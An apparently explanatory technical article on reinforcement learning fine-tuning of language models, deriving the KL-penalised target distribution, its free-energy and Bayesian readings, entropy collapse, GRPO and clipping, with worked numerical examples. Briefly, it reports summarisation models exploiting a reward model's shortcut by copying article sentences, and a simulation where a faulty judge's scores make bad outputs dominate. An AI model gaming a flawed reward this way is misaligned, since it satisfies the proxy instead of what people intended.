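# Temperature, free energy and entropy collapse in reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language models

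## How reinforcement learning fine-tuning works

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning is a late stage in training a large language model. It begins after the model has learned to continue text by imitating a very large body of it. During fine-tuning, the model writes its own responses to a set of prompts, a scoring procedure gives each response a number called the reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Developers use the method to make models follow instructions and improve at mathematics and programming.

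This kind of training tends to make a model less random as well as more accurate. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models from four families. Without any measure to maintain it, the randomness of the models' output dropped sharply at the start of training and then fell towards zero. This raises the questions of what determines how random the trained model is and whether the loss of randomness affects what it can do.

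### From logits to the probability of a response

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the model that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used for an early experiment with the method, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given the text so far, the network computes one real number for every token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. The softmax function converts the logits $z$ into probabilities:

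$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Here $s$ is the text so far, $a$ is a candidate for the next token, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The program that runs the model draws one token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. Before computing the probabilities, it often divides the logits by a number called the sampling temperature.

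The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in place. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$,

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Such products become very small. A response of 500 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about $10^{-23}$, and for this reason software adds logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions is a policy. The language model is the policy $\pi$, and its action is either the next token or the complete response, depending on which description is more convenient.

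### Where the reward comes from

No formula measures qualities of a response such as helpfulness or style, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second network to predict human judgements. Ziegler and colleagues showed people four continuations of a text, asked them to pick the best, and fitted a reward model so that its scores gave the chosen continuation a high probability. About 5,000 comparisons were enough for the style tasks, while the summarisation models used 60,000. The summarisation models learned to copy whole sentences from the article. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that the raters had used copying as a quick sign of accuracy, a shortcut that the reward model would have learned from their choices.

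Other tasks have answers that a program can check. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training in which a verification function replaces the reward model. A response earns a fixed reward if its answer is correct and nothing otherwise. For a mathematics problem, the function compares the final answer with the known one and does not assess the reasoning before it.

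A reward model is reliable only on text similar to what it was trained on. To keep the policy near such text, developers save a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model $\pi_0$, and penalize the policy for drifting from it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, applied this penalty at every token for that reason. Ziegler and colleagues pointed out that the penalty also acts as an entropy bonus, keeping the policy random. A checker that compares answers is harder to exploit than a learned reward, and many RLVR programs switch the penalty off, as Lambert (2025) observes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

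### One training step

A training step begins with a batch of prompts. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of responses, typically between 8 and 64, and the reward model or the checker scores each one. The training algorithm then converts each score into an advantage, which is how much better the response scored than a baseline for its prompt. The sign of the advantage determines whether the optimiser should make the response more or less probable.

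Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes the baseline from the group itself. If the $G$ responses to a prompt earned rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Take eight responses, two of them correct, with rewards of 1 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. With a single correct response among the eight, that response would have an advantage of 2.65; rare successes count for more. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean and the prompt teaches nothing, and Cui and colleagues drop such prompts from their batches. Some later versions of GRPO leave out the division by the standard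 deviation.

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it can distinguish the decisive step of a solution from the filler around it only by averaging over many responses. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains an additional network to estimate a baseline at each token. GRPO omits that network, which is usually about as large as the policy, and so saves much memory and computation.

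The advantages then enter the policy gradient, the direction in parameter space that raises the expected reward fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, $\theta$ are the model's parameters, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and the policy's own responses, and $A_t$ is the advantage at token $t$. The gradient of $\log \pi_\theta$ is the direction in which to change the parameters to make a token more probable. A positive advantage moves the parameters in that direction, and a negative one moves them the opposite way. REINFORCE, the classical algorithm, estimates this average from samples and updates the parameters accordingly. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the sampled action leaves the average gradient unchanged, as Lambert notes, but makes the estimate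 much less noisy.

In the three-token example, suppose each logit can change independently. The policy draws the middle token, with probability 0.245, and the response turns out well, with an advantage of 1. The gradient with respect to that token's logit is 1 − 0.245 = 0.755. For the other two logits it is minus their probabilities, −0.665 and −0.090. A step of size 0.1 changes the logits to 1.93, 1.08 and −0.01, which raises the middle token's probability from 0.245 to 0.271. The combined probability of the other two tokens falls by the same amount, since probabilities add up to one. In a real network the logits share parameters, so an update on one piece of text also shifts probabilities on others.

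DeepSeekMath used reinforcement learning to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on worked solutions. It used about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 responses to each. Accuracy rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of easier school problems.

### The importance ratio and clipping

That run made one update per batch of responses. Developers now commonly make several, because generating responses is slow and reusing them speeds up training. Lambert gives one to four gradient steps per batch as the usual range. From the second step onwards, however, the responses come from a policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ that is slightly out of date, whereas the policy gradient calls for samples from the current one. The importance ratio corrects for the difference:

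$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The ratio equals 1 at the first step on a batch and moves away from 1 as the policy changes. In the example above, one step changes the middle token's ratio to 0.271/0.245, or about 1.11.

Repeated steps on the same samples can push a policy too far. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dealt with this by clipping, and GRPO inherited their objective. For each token the optimiser maximises

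$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\ 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\ 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\, A_t\big)$$

The clip function returns $\rho_t$ when it lies between the two bounds and the nearer bound when it does not. Schulman and colleagues used one width for both sides and suggested 0.2, which lets the ratio range from 0.8 to 1.2. GRPO averages the expression over the tokens of each response and over the responses in the group, then subtracts the drift penalty if there is one. While the ratio is still 1, the gradient at each token is the same as the policy gradient's. Further out, what happens depends on the sign of the advantage:

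| | Ratio below $1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ | Ratio between the bounds | Ratio above $1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | raise the probability | raise the probability | no update (clip-high) |
| Negative advantage | no update (clip-low) | lower the probability | lower the probability |

Clipping cancels an update only where the token's probability has already moved far enough in the intended direction. In the example, the middle token's probability could rise to about 0.294 before clip-high stopped it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, found that clip-low makes the policy more random, while clip-high makes it less random.

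The evidence that clipping stabilises training is fairly good. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no clipping or other restraint. These tasks are very different from language modelling, but *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports a similar contrast for a small language model on GSM8K, where plain REINFORCE broke down and the clipped versions did not. Removing the importance ratio as a weight, while still using it to decide what to clip, made almost no difference.

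### Entropy, KL divergence and pass@k

Shannon entropy measures how uncertain a draw from a distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities $p_i$,

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. The distribution 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 has an entropy of 0.83 nats. Three equally likely tokens have an entropy of log 3, or 1.10 nats, the maximum for three outcomes, while probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give only 0.11 nats. The exponential of the entropy is an effective number of choices, so 0.83 nats corresponds to about 2.3 equally likely tokens. Policy entropy, which training programs usually report, is the average entropy over the token positions in the model's responses.

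The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another, and it is the usual form of the drift penalty:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

If the reference model gives two answers 0.5 each and the trained policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, which is 0.37 nats. Exchanging the two distributions gives 0.51. As Taricco (2026), in *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, the divergence is never negative, is zero only when the distributions agree, and depends on their order. With the penalty included, training maximises

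$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

and the KL coefficient $\beta$ fixes how much reward a given amount of drift must bring in to be worthwhile. DeepSeekMath set it to 0.04.

Neither quantity says whether the answers are any good. Pass@k does: it is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled responses to a prompt is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k for large $k$ also depends on how varied the attempts are. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) estimates it by drawing $n$ responses, with $n$ at least $k$, counting the $c$ correct ones, and computing

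$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ responses that contain no correct one. With 2 correct responses out of 10, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. Putting the observed accuracy of 0.2 into $1-(1-p)^k$ instead gives 0.67, and this simpler estimate is too low on average.

DeepSeekMath gave an early hint that the choice of measure matters. Its reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the majority answer across samples, but did not improve pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. The trained model had become more consistent, apparently without becoming able to solve problems it could not solve before. This result came from one 7-billion-parameter model trained with a learned reward, so it does not establish whether the same is true of later RLVR runs.

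### Free energy in physics

A small physical system in contact with surroundings at temperature $T$ is in state $s$ with probability $e^{-E_s/T}/Z$, where $E_s$ is the energy of the state and the units make Boltzmann's constant equal to 1. The partition function $Z = \sum_s e^{-E_s/T}$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The free energy of any distribution over the states is its average energy minus $T$ times its entropy. The distribution $e^{-E_s/T}/Z$ has the lowest possible free energy, which is $-T \log Z$.

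A system with two states, of energies 0 and 1, has the partition function $1 + e^{-1} = 1.37$ at $T = 1$, which gives the states probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. The average energy is 0.27 and the entropy is 0.58, so the free energy is −0.31, which equals $-\log 1.37$. Always staying in the lower state would give a free energy of 0, and an even split would give −0.19, both worse. At $T = 0.2$ the upper state's probability falls to 0.007, so the system is almost always in the lower state. At $T = 5$ it rises to 0.45, close to an even split.

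The penalised training objective is a free energy with its sign reversed, if the energy of a response is its negative reward, the temperature is $\beta$, and entropy is measured relative to the reference model, as $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$. Minimising this free energy therefore maximises the objective. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call $\beta$ a temperature in their formula for the target distribution, which is the distribution that maximises the objective. They also note that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the responses with the highest reward. Cui and colleagues ran their experiments without the penalty by default, setting $\beta$ to zero.

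## Deriving the distribution that the objective aims at

With the drift penalty, exactly one distribution over responses maximises the training objective, and we can derive it in a few lines of algebra. From it we can calculate how random a perfectly optimised model would be at each value of $\beta$, and compare real runs with that.

The whole derivation uses one example, a prompt with four possible responses. A and B are correct, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.15 and 0.05. C and D are wrong, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. A correct response gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, so the reference model's average reward is 0.2. Entropy here means the entropy of the distribution over whole responses.

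### The closed form

For one prompt, the objective is a single sum over responses:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

The reward $r(y)$ is the same number as $\beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Written that way, it fits inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it added up to one. Dividing it by its total makes it one:

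$$Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

The denominator is therefore $Z\,\pi^*(y)$. Substituting this, and using the fact that the policy's probabilities add up to one, gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The policy appears only in the second term, where the divergence has a minimum of zero, reached only at $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy, and $\beta \log Z$ is the best attainable value. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) derives the same target with a Lagrange multiplier, under the conditions that $\beta$ is positive, the reward has an upper bound, and the reference model gives some probability to every response the policy can produce. Each prompt has its own $Z$ and target. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based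 Models* (Tan and Hong, 2025) shows that, over a set of prompts, the policy falls short of the best attainable value by $\beta$ times its average divergence from those targets.

At $\beta = 0.5$, the weight of each correct response is multiplied by $e^2$, or 7.39. The weights of the four responses become 1.108, 0.369, 0.5 and 0.3, which add up to $Z = 2.278$. Dividing by $Z$ gives target probabilities of 0.487, 0.162, 0.220 and 0.132. This target has an average reward of 0.649 and a divergence of 0.474 nats from the reference model. The objective is therefore 0.649 − 0.5 × 0.474 = 0.41, which matches $\beta \log Z$ = 0.5 × 0.823 = 0.41.

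The identity also gives the objective's value for every other policy. A policy that always answers A earns the full reward of 1, but its KL divergence from the reference model is log(1/0.15), or 1.90 nats, which reduces its objective to 0.05. The untrained reference model scores 0.20, so at this temperature collapsing onto a single correct answer gives a lower objective than not training.

Some developers set a limit on drift and maximise reward within it. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that the solution has the same exponential form, with the inverse temperature chosen so that the drift equals the limit. It also proves that if a policy within the limit earns $\epsilon$ less reward than the best one, its divergence from the target is at most $\epsilon/\beta$. This guarantee weakens as $\beta$ shrinks. At $\beta = 0.5$, a shortfall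 of 0.01 allows a divergence of at most 0.02 nats, but at $\beta = 0.01$ it allows up to 1 nat, so two policies with nearly equal rewards could differ greatly in entropy.

### Matching the terms to free energy

The correspondence with physics is exact, term by term. The last column gives the values for the example's target at $\beta = 0.5$.

| Physics | Fine-tuning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Energy of a state | $-r(y)$ | −1 or 0 |
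| Temperature | $\beta$ | 0.5 |
| Inverse temperature | $1/\beta$ | 2 |
| Average energy | $-\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]$ | −0.649 |
| Entropy | $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0)$ | −0.474 |
| Free energy | $-J(\pi)$ | −0.41 |
| Lowest free energy | $-\beta \log Z$ | −0.41 |

In the entropy row, $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ would equal the ordinary entropy minus the constant $\log N$ if the reference model gave all $N$ possible responses the same probability, and the analogy would then carry over unchanged. But a real reference model is far from uniform, so the policy approaches the reference model as the temperature $\beta$ becomes very large, whereas a physical system with finitely many states approaches equal probabilities.

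Papers write the penalty's coefficient differently. Korbak and colleagues, Tan and Hong, and Fan multiply the penalty by $\beta$. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, multiplies it by $1/\beta$, as do Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*. Their $\beta$ is an inverse temperature, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls it. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BRAT*, write $\eta$ for the same quantity. Copying a value of 0.04 from one convention into the other would make the penalty 625 times too strong or too weak.

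### What happens to entropy as the temperature falls

Lowering $\beta$ moves the target in the example from the reference model towards certain success:

| $\beta$ | A | B | C | D | Average reward | KL from $\pi_0$ | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| → ∞ | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 0.303 | 0.101 | 0.372 | 0.223 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 1.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.487 | 0.162 | 0.220 | 0.132 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 1.25 |
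| 0.25 | 0.699 | 0.233 | 0.043 | 0.026 | 0.93 | 1.27 | 0.82 |
| → 0 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.61 | 0.56 |

The divergence from the reference model rises at every step, as the analogy with cooling suggests. Ordinary entropy, however, first rises from 1.14 nats to a peak of about 1.31 near $\beta = 0.78$, because the reference model gives more probability to wrong answers than to right ones, and the reward at first makes the two more equal. Entropy then falls and levels off at 0.56.

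It levels off above zero because A and B have the same reward. Their weights are multiplied by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 3 to 1 at every temperature. The ratio of C to D stays at 5 to 3 for the same reason. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability of the wrong answers goes to zero and the correct ones keep their proportions. Exact optimisation of a right-or-wrong reward thus leads to the reference model conditioned on being right, which is the distribution obtained by sampling the reference model and discarding every wrong response. Its divergence from the reference model is the logarithm of one over the reference model's accuracy, here log 5, or 1.61 nats.

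For a mathematics problem, the correct responses include every sound way of writing out a solution. If the reference model spreads its correct responses over many of these, the target keeps that variety however small $\beta$ is. In the runs of Cui and colleagues, entropy dropped to near zero. A policy that matched this target would not do that unless the reference model's correct responses were almost all alike.

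Cui and colleagues, however, trained with $\beta$ set to zero, which differs from the limit of small $\beta$. With no penalty, every distribution over A and B scores exactly 1, including always A, always B and an even split. Their entropies range from 0 to 0.69 nats, and which distribution training reaches depends on the optimiser and the starting point.

Two idealised optimisers show how much this matters. Tan and Hong solve for the path of natural gradient ascent, which measures step size by the change in probabilities rather than parameters. When the probability of each response can change freely, the policy after time $t$ belongs to the same exponential family, with inverse temperature $(1 - e^{-\beta t})/\beta$. With $\beta$ at zero this is $t$, so the policy keeps the 3 to 1 ratio and ends at 0.75 and 0.25, even without a penalty. Ordinary gradient ascent on four separate logits instead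 widens A's lead over B, because the gradient for each correct answer's logit is proportional to that answer's probability. By the time accuracy reaches 94%, A has 97% of the probability on correct answers, and its share approaches 100% in the limit.

Adding a small penalty makes the 3 to 1 mixture a slightly better policy. Always answering A adds log(1/0.75), or 0.29 nats, of drift compared with the conditioned reference model. At a coefficient of 0.04, the value in DeepSeekMath, the penalty for this extra drift is equivalent to losing 0.012 of reward. The exact optimum preserves variety among correct answers, but the gradient that would restore lost variety can be small compared with the noise from estimating rewards with a handful of samples.

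### How fast the reward grows

Write $\lambda = 1/\beta$ for the inverse temperature and $m$ for the target's average reward. Differentiating $\log Z$ with respect to $\lambda$ gives

$$\frac{d \log Z}{d\lambda} = \frac{\sum_y \pi_0(y)\, r(y)\, e^{\lambda r(y)}}{Z} = m$$

Since $\log \pi^*(y) = \log \pi_0(y) + \lambda r(y) - \log Z$, each target probability changes at the rate $\pi^*(y)\,(r(y) - m)$. Responses with above-average reward gain probability and the others lose it. The average reward therefore changes at the rate

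$$\frac{dm}{d\lambda} = \sum_y r(y)\, \pi^*(y)\, (r(y) - m) = \mathrm{Var}_{\pi^*}(r)$$

As the inverse temperature increases, the target distribution's expected reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of its rewards, so it stops rising when those rewards are all the same. Physicists use the same identity to calculate a system's heat capacity from the fluctuations of its energy.

For a right-or-wrong reward, the variance is $m(1-m)$, as Tan and Hong note, and solving the equation shows that the odds of a correct answer are the reference model's odds times $e^{1/\beta}$. In the example, the odds start at 0.25, and at $\beta = 0.5$ they are 0.25 × 7.39, or 1.85, which is an accuracy of 0.649. Tan and Hong also derive an approximate rule in which accuracy falls linearly with the exponential of entropy. The rule assumes the policy is near a target that is always right. Further from that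 target, the rule can fail and even get the direction of the change wrong. In the example, accuracy doubles from 0.20 to 0.40 while entropy rises.

The variance also links reward to drift. Zhou and colleagues prove two exact formulas, in which $V_s$ is the variance of the reward at inverse temperature $s$:

$$m_\lambda - m_0 = \int_0^\lambda V_s\, ds, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_0) = \int_0^\lambda s\, V_s\, ds$$

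When $\lambda$ is small, the variance has hardly moved from its value under the reference model, $\sigma^2$. The gain is then about $\lambda\sigma^2$ and the divergence about $\lambda^2\sigma^2/2$. Eliminating $\lambda$ gives

$$m_\lambda - m_0 \approx \sigma \sqrt{2\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_0)}$$

Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence throughout training, and Korbak and colleagues wrote that their view could not yet explain this. The approximation explains it for small drift. If the reference model's rewards follow a normal distribution, the square-root law is exact at any distance, because the exponential factor shifts the rewards without changing their variance. Averaging over prompts preserves the small-drift law, with $\sigma^2$ as the average variance within a prompt.

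The formula is less accurate for right-or-wrong rewards, which are not normally distributed. In the example, $\sigma$ is 0.4. At $\beta = 10$ the formula predicts a gain of 0.0163 and the true gain is 0.0165, but at $\beta = 0.5$ it predicts 0.39 and the true gain is 0.45. The error grows because the reward variance increases as accuracy approaches one half, where it is largest. Zhou and colleagues compared the small-drift approximations with exact values, using responses to mathematics and programming problems sampled from two 8-billion-parameter models. The approximations differed substantially from the exact values once $1/\beta$ reached 2. The comparison involved no training, so it tests the arithmetic of the target but not whether a trained policy follows it.

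A policy in the middle of training need not lie on the exponential family at all. Mroueh covers that case with an upper bound. If the rewards are sub-Gaussian under the reference model, meaning that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, then every policy satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r] \le s\sqrt{2\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$$

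No training algorithm can exceed this limit. The constant $s$ can be larger than the standard deviation, which is why the example's gain of 0.45 can exceed 0.39. For any reward between 0 and 1, $s = 0.5$ is sufficient and gives a limit of 0.49. If the reward has heavier tails, the limit includes an additional term proportional to the divergence itself, so reward can grow faster than the square root of the divergence.

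The exponential family explains why a square-root curve appears, and the bound explains why no method rises above such a curve. Neither result proves that an actual run stays close to the curve. For a right-or-wrong reward, the curve must also end, because accuracy cannot exceed 1 and the reference model conditioned on a correct answer reaches 1 at a finite divergence.

### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues interpret the target as the result of Bayesian inference. The reference model is the prior, the factor $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. For the evidence to be a probability, no reward may exceed zero. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) ensures this by subtracting the highest reward from every reward, which changes $Z$ but not the target. One can then define a yes-or-no variable $O$ that is "yes" for response $y$ with probability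 $e^{r(y)/\beta}$.

In the example, the shifted rewards are 0 and −1. At $\beta = 0.5$, a correct response yields "yes" with certainty and a wrong one with probability $e^{-2}$, or 0.135. Averaged over responses from the reference model, the probability of "yes" is 0.308, so Bayes' rule gives A a posterior probability of 0.15/0.308, or 0.487, as before. We can therefore sample from the target without training by drawing responses from the reference model, keeping every correct one, and keeping each wrong one with probability 0.135.

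Training enters as an approximation to the posterior. For any policy $\pi$, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\log p(O = \text{yes}) \ge \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]}{\beta} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The right-hand side is the training objective with shifted rewards, divided by $\beta$. The two sides differ by $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Variational inference, a standard method in statistics, fits a manageable distribution to a posterior by raising such a bound.

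Korbak and colleagues argue from this equivalence that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They say that without the penalty, the model would collapse onto the highest-scoring responses even if the reward perfectly measured what people want. Methods that fit a target distribution without reinforcement learning work about as well as the penalised objective, so Korbak and colleagues conclude that the objective succeeds because it fits a distribution, not because it maximises reward. In *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) states more formally that reinforcement learning from human feedback is a special case of distribution matching, which is strictly more general.

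Their practical argument is the stronger one. The Bayesian view separates choosing a target from reaching it, so a bad result can come from a poor target or from failed optimisation. If the example's model ends up always answering A, the optimisation must have failed, because the target gives B a third of A's probability. The same separation explains why quite different procedures can lead to similar models. Best-of-$N$ sampling, for instance, draws $N$ responses and returns the one with the highest reward. Yang and colleagues prove that for long responses it approaches the target of penalised training, although their proof assumes that tokens are independent and that rewards add up token by token.

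The argument against reward maximisation is weaker for RLVR than for the learned rewards that Korbak and colleagues had in mind. A learned reward rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, so its maximum is usually a single text. A checker gives every correct response the same score, so the unpenalised objective has many optima, some of them as varied as the reference model's own correct answers. The claim that fitting a target explains the success is also hard to reconcile with the many RLVR runs that have no penalty ($\beta = 0$). These runs have no unique target to fit, yet the models still become more accurate. Their entropy does tend to collapse, as Korbak and colleagues would expect, but the cause must be how the optimiser moves among equally good policies.

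Korbak and colleagues argue that variety is useful even when a user wants one right answer, because a full distribution shows how uncertain the model is, and some methods improve accuracy by comparing several samples. They concede that there is a case for caring only about the single best output in translation and summarisation.

The word "evidence" can also mislead, because in ordinary Bayesian inference the data fix the strength of the evidence, whereas here the developer sets it by choosing $\beta$. Fan therefore uses the term "generalised posterior". The formula also does not correct a faulty reward, so a correct update can rest on false evidence. In one of the simulations by Dandapanthula and colleagues, the reference model gives a total probability of 0.01 to some bad outputs, which a faulty judge scores 6 points above the good ones. At an inverse temperature of 2, their weight grows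 by a factor of $e^{12}$ relative to the good ones, and the target gives them more than 99.9% of the probability.

### Origins of the form

This mathematics predates its use on language models. In 2005 Hilbert Kappen showed that, for a class of noisy control problems, the lowest achievable cost is a free energy in which the noise level acts as the temperature. In 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues inferred people's goals from their behaviour by assuming that a path's probability grows exponentially with its reward. Their work became a starting point for maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards randomness and so corresponds to a uniform reference model.

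In Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun's 2013 thermodynamic account of decisions, a decision-maker begins with habitual behaviour and is penalised for each nat of departure from it. The inverse temperature measures how much information processing the decision-maker can do. When it is zero, the decision-maker acts from habit, and as it approaches infinity, the decision-maker maximises utility. In fine-tuning, the reference model takes the place of habit, but the developer chooses $\beta$, and it does not measure any limit on the model's computation. Sergey Levine's 2018 tutorial on control as probabilistic inference set out the version with a binary variable for optimality, and Korbak and colleagues take their derivation from that framework. They also note that Jaques and colleagues used the penalised objective to fine-tune sequence models in 2017, and by 2019 called it KL control.

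Emanuel Todorov's work of 2006 is the closest in structure to text generation. He studied problems in which a controller changes a system's natural transition probabilities and pays the KL divergence as its cost, and he found that the optimal transitions are the natural ones reweighted by an exponentiated value. For a language model the natural transitions are the reference model's next-token probabilities. Let $Z(s)$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's completions of the text $s$. The target's probability for the next token $a$ is then

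$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\, \frac{Z(s, a)}{Z(s)}$$

With a right-or-wrong reward and $\beta$ near zero, the fraction is the reference model's chance of success after the token divided by its chance before it. Suppose responses A and C begin with one token, and B and D with another. The reference model gives A and C's token a probability of 0.65 and succeeds 23% of the time after it, compared with 20% overall, so the target raises the token's probability to 0.75. A token that leaves the chance of success unchanged keeps its reference probability, so exact optimisation would leave the model as uncertain as before wherever the choice of token doesn't affect the chance of success.

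## Choosing the KL coefficient and checking its effect

The effect of the KL coefficient $\beta$ depends on the scale of the reward. The target distribution depends on the reward and $\beta$ only through $r/\beta$, so doubling every reward changes the target exactly as halving $\beta$ would. A coefficient copied from a project with differently scaled rewards can therefore act as a quite different temperature. Training may also stop well short of the target or optimize toward a different one, so developers also need to check the coefficient's effect on the trained model.

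### What a given coefficient means

The table again uses a prompt that the reference model answers correctly 20% of the time, with a right-or-wrong reward, so the exact target multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. The last column gives the penalty for a 1,000-token response that drifts by 0.05 nats per token, or 50 nats in total.

| $\beta$ | Factor on the odds | Target accuracy | Penalty for 50 nats of drift |
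|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.40 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.9998 | 5 |
| 0.001 | about $10^{434}$ | 1, to over 400 decimal places | 0.05 |

With a KL coefficient of either 0.1 or 0.001, a perfectly optimised model would almost always be right on this prompt. The two coefficients would give noticeably different accuracy only on prompts that the reference model solves less than about once in a thousand attempts. They differ more in how strongly they penalise incidental drift, such as changes of style or length. The penalty for 50 nats of drift is five times the reward for a correct answer at 0.1, and a twentieth of that reward at 0.001.

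Normalising advantages also changes the temperature. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group but leaves the penalty outside that division. With two correct responses out of eight, right and wrong answers differ by 2.31 instead of 1, so a coefficient of 0.04 acts like 0.017. With one correct response out of 64, it acts like 0.005. The standard deviation also shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%, so the temperature falls on prompts where the model is already nearly certain. If the program subtracts the penalty from the reward before normalising, the division scales both by the same factor and their ratio stays the same.

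Response length also changes the effect of a given coefficient. The divergence between two distributions over whole responses is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the policy's responses. Some programs use the average per token instead of the sum when they subtract the penalty from the reward. For a response of 1,000 tokens, a coefficient of 0.1 on the average equals 0.0001 on the sum, so longer responses can drift further in total for the same penalty. GRPO averages both the advantage term and the penalty over tokens, which leaves the balance between them unchanged.

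### Settings in published runs

Many RLVR teams use no KL penalty. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) left it out because earlier work had found better performance and broader exploration without it. DAPO, an open-source training system from 2025, dropped it to let the model explore and to save the memory that a reference model occupies, according to *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025).

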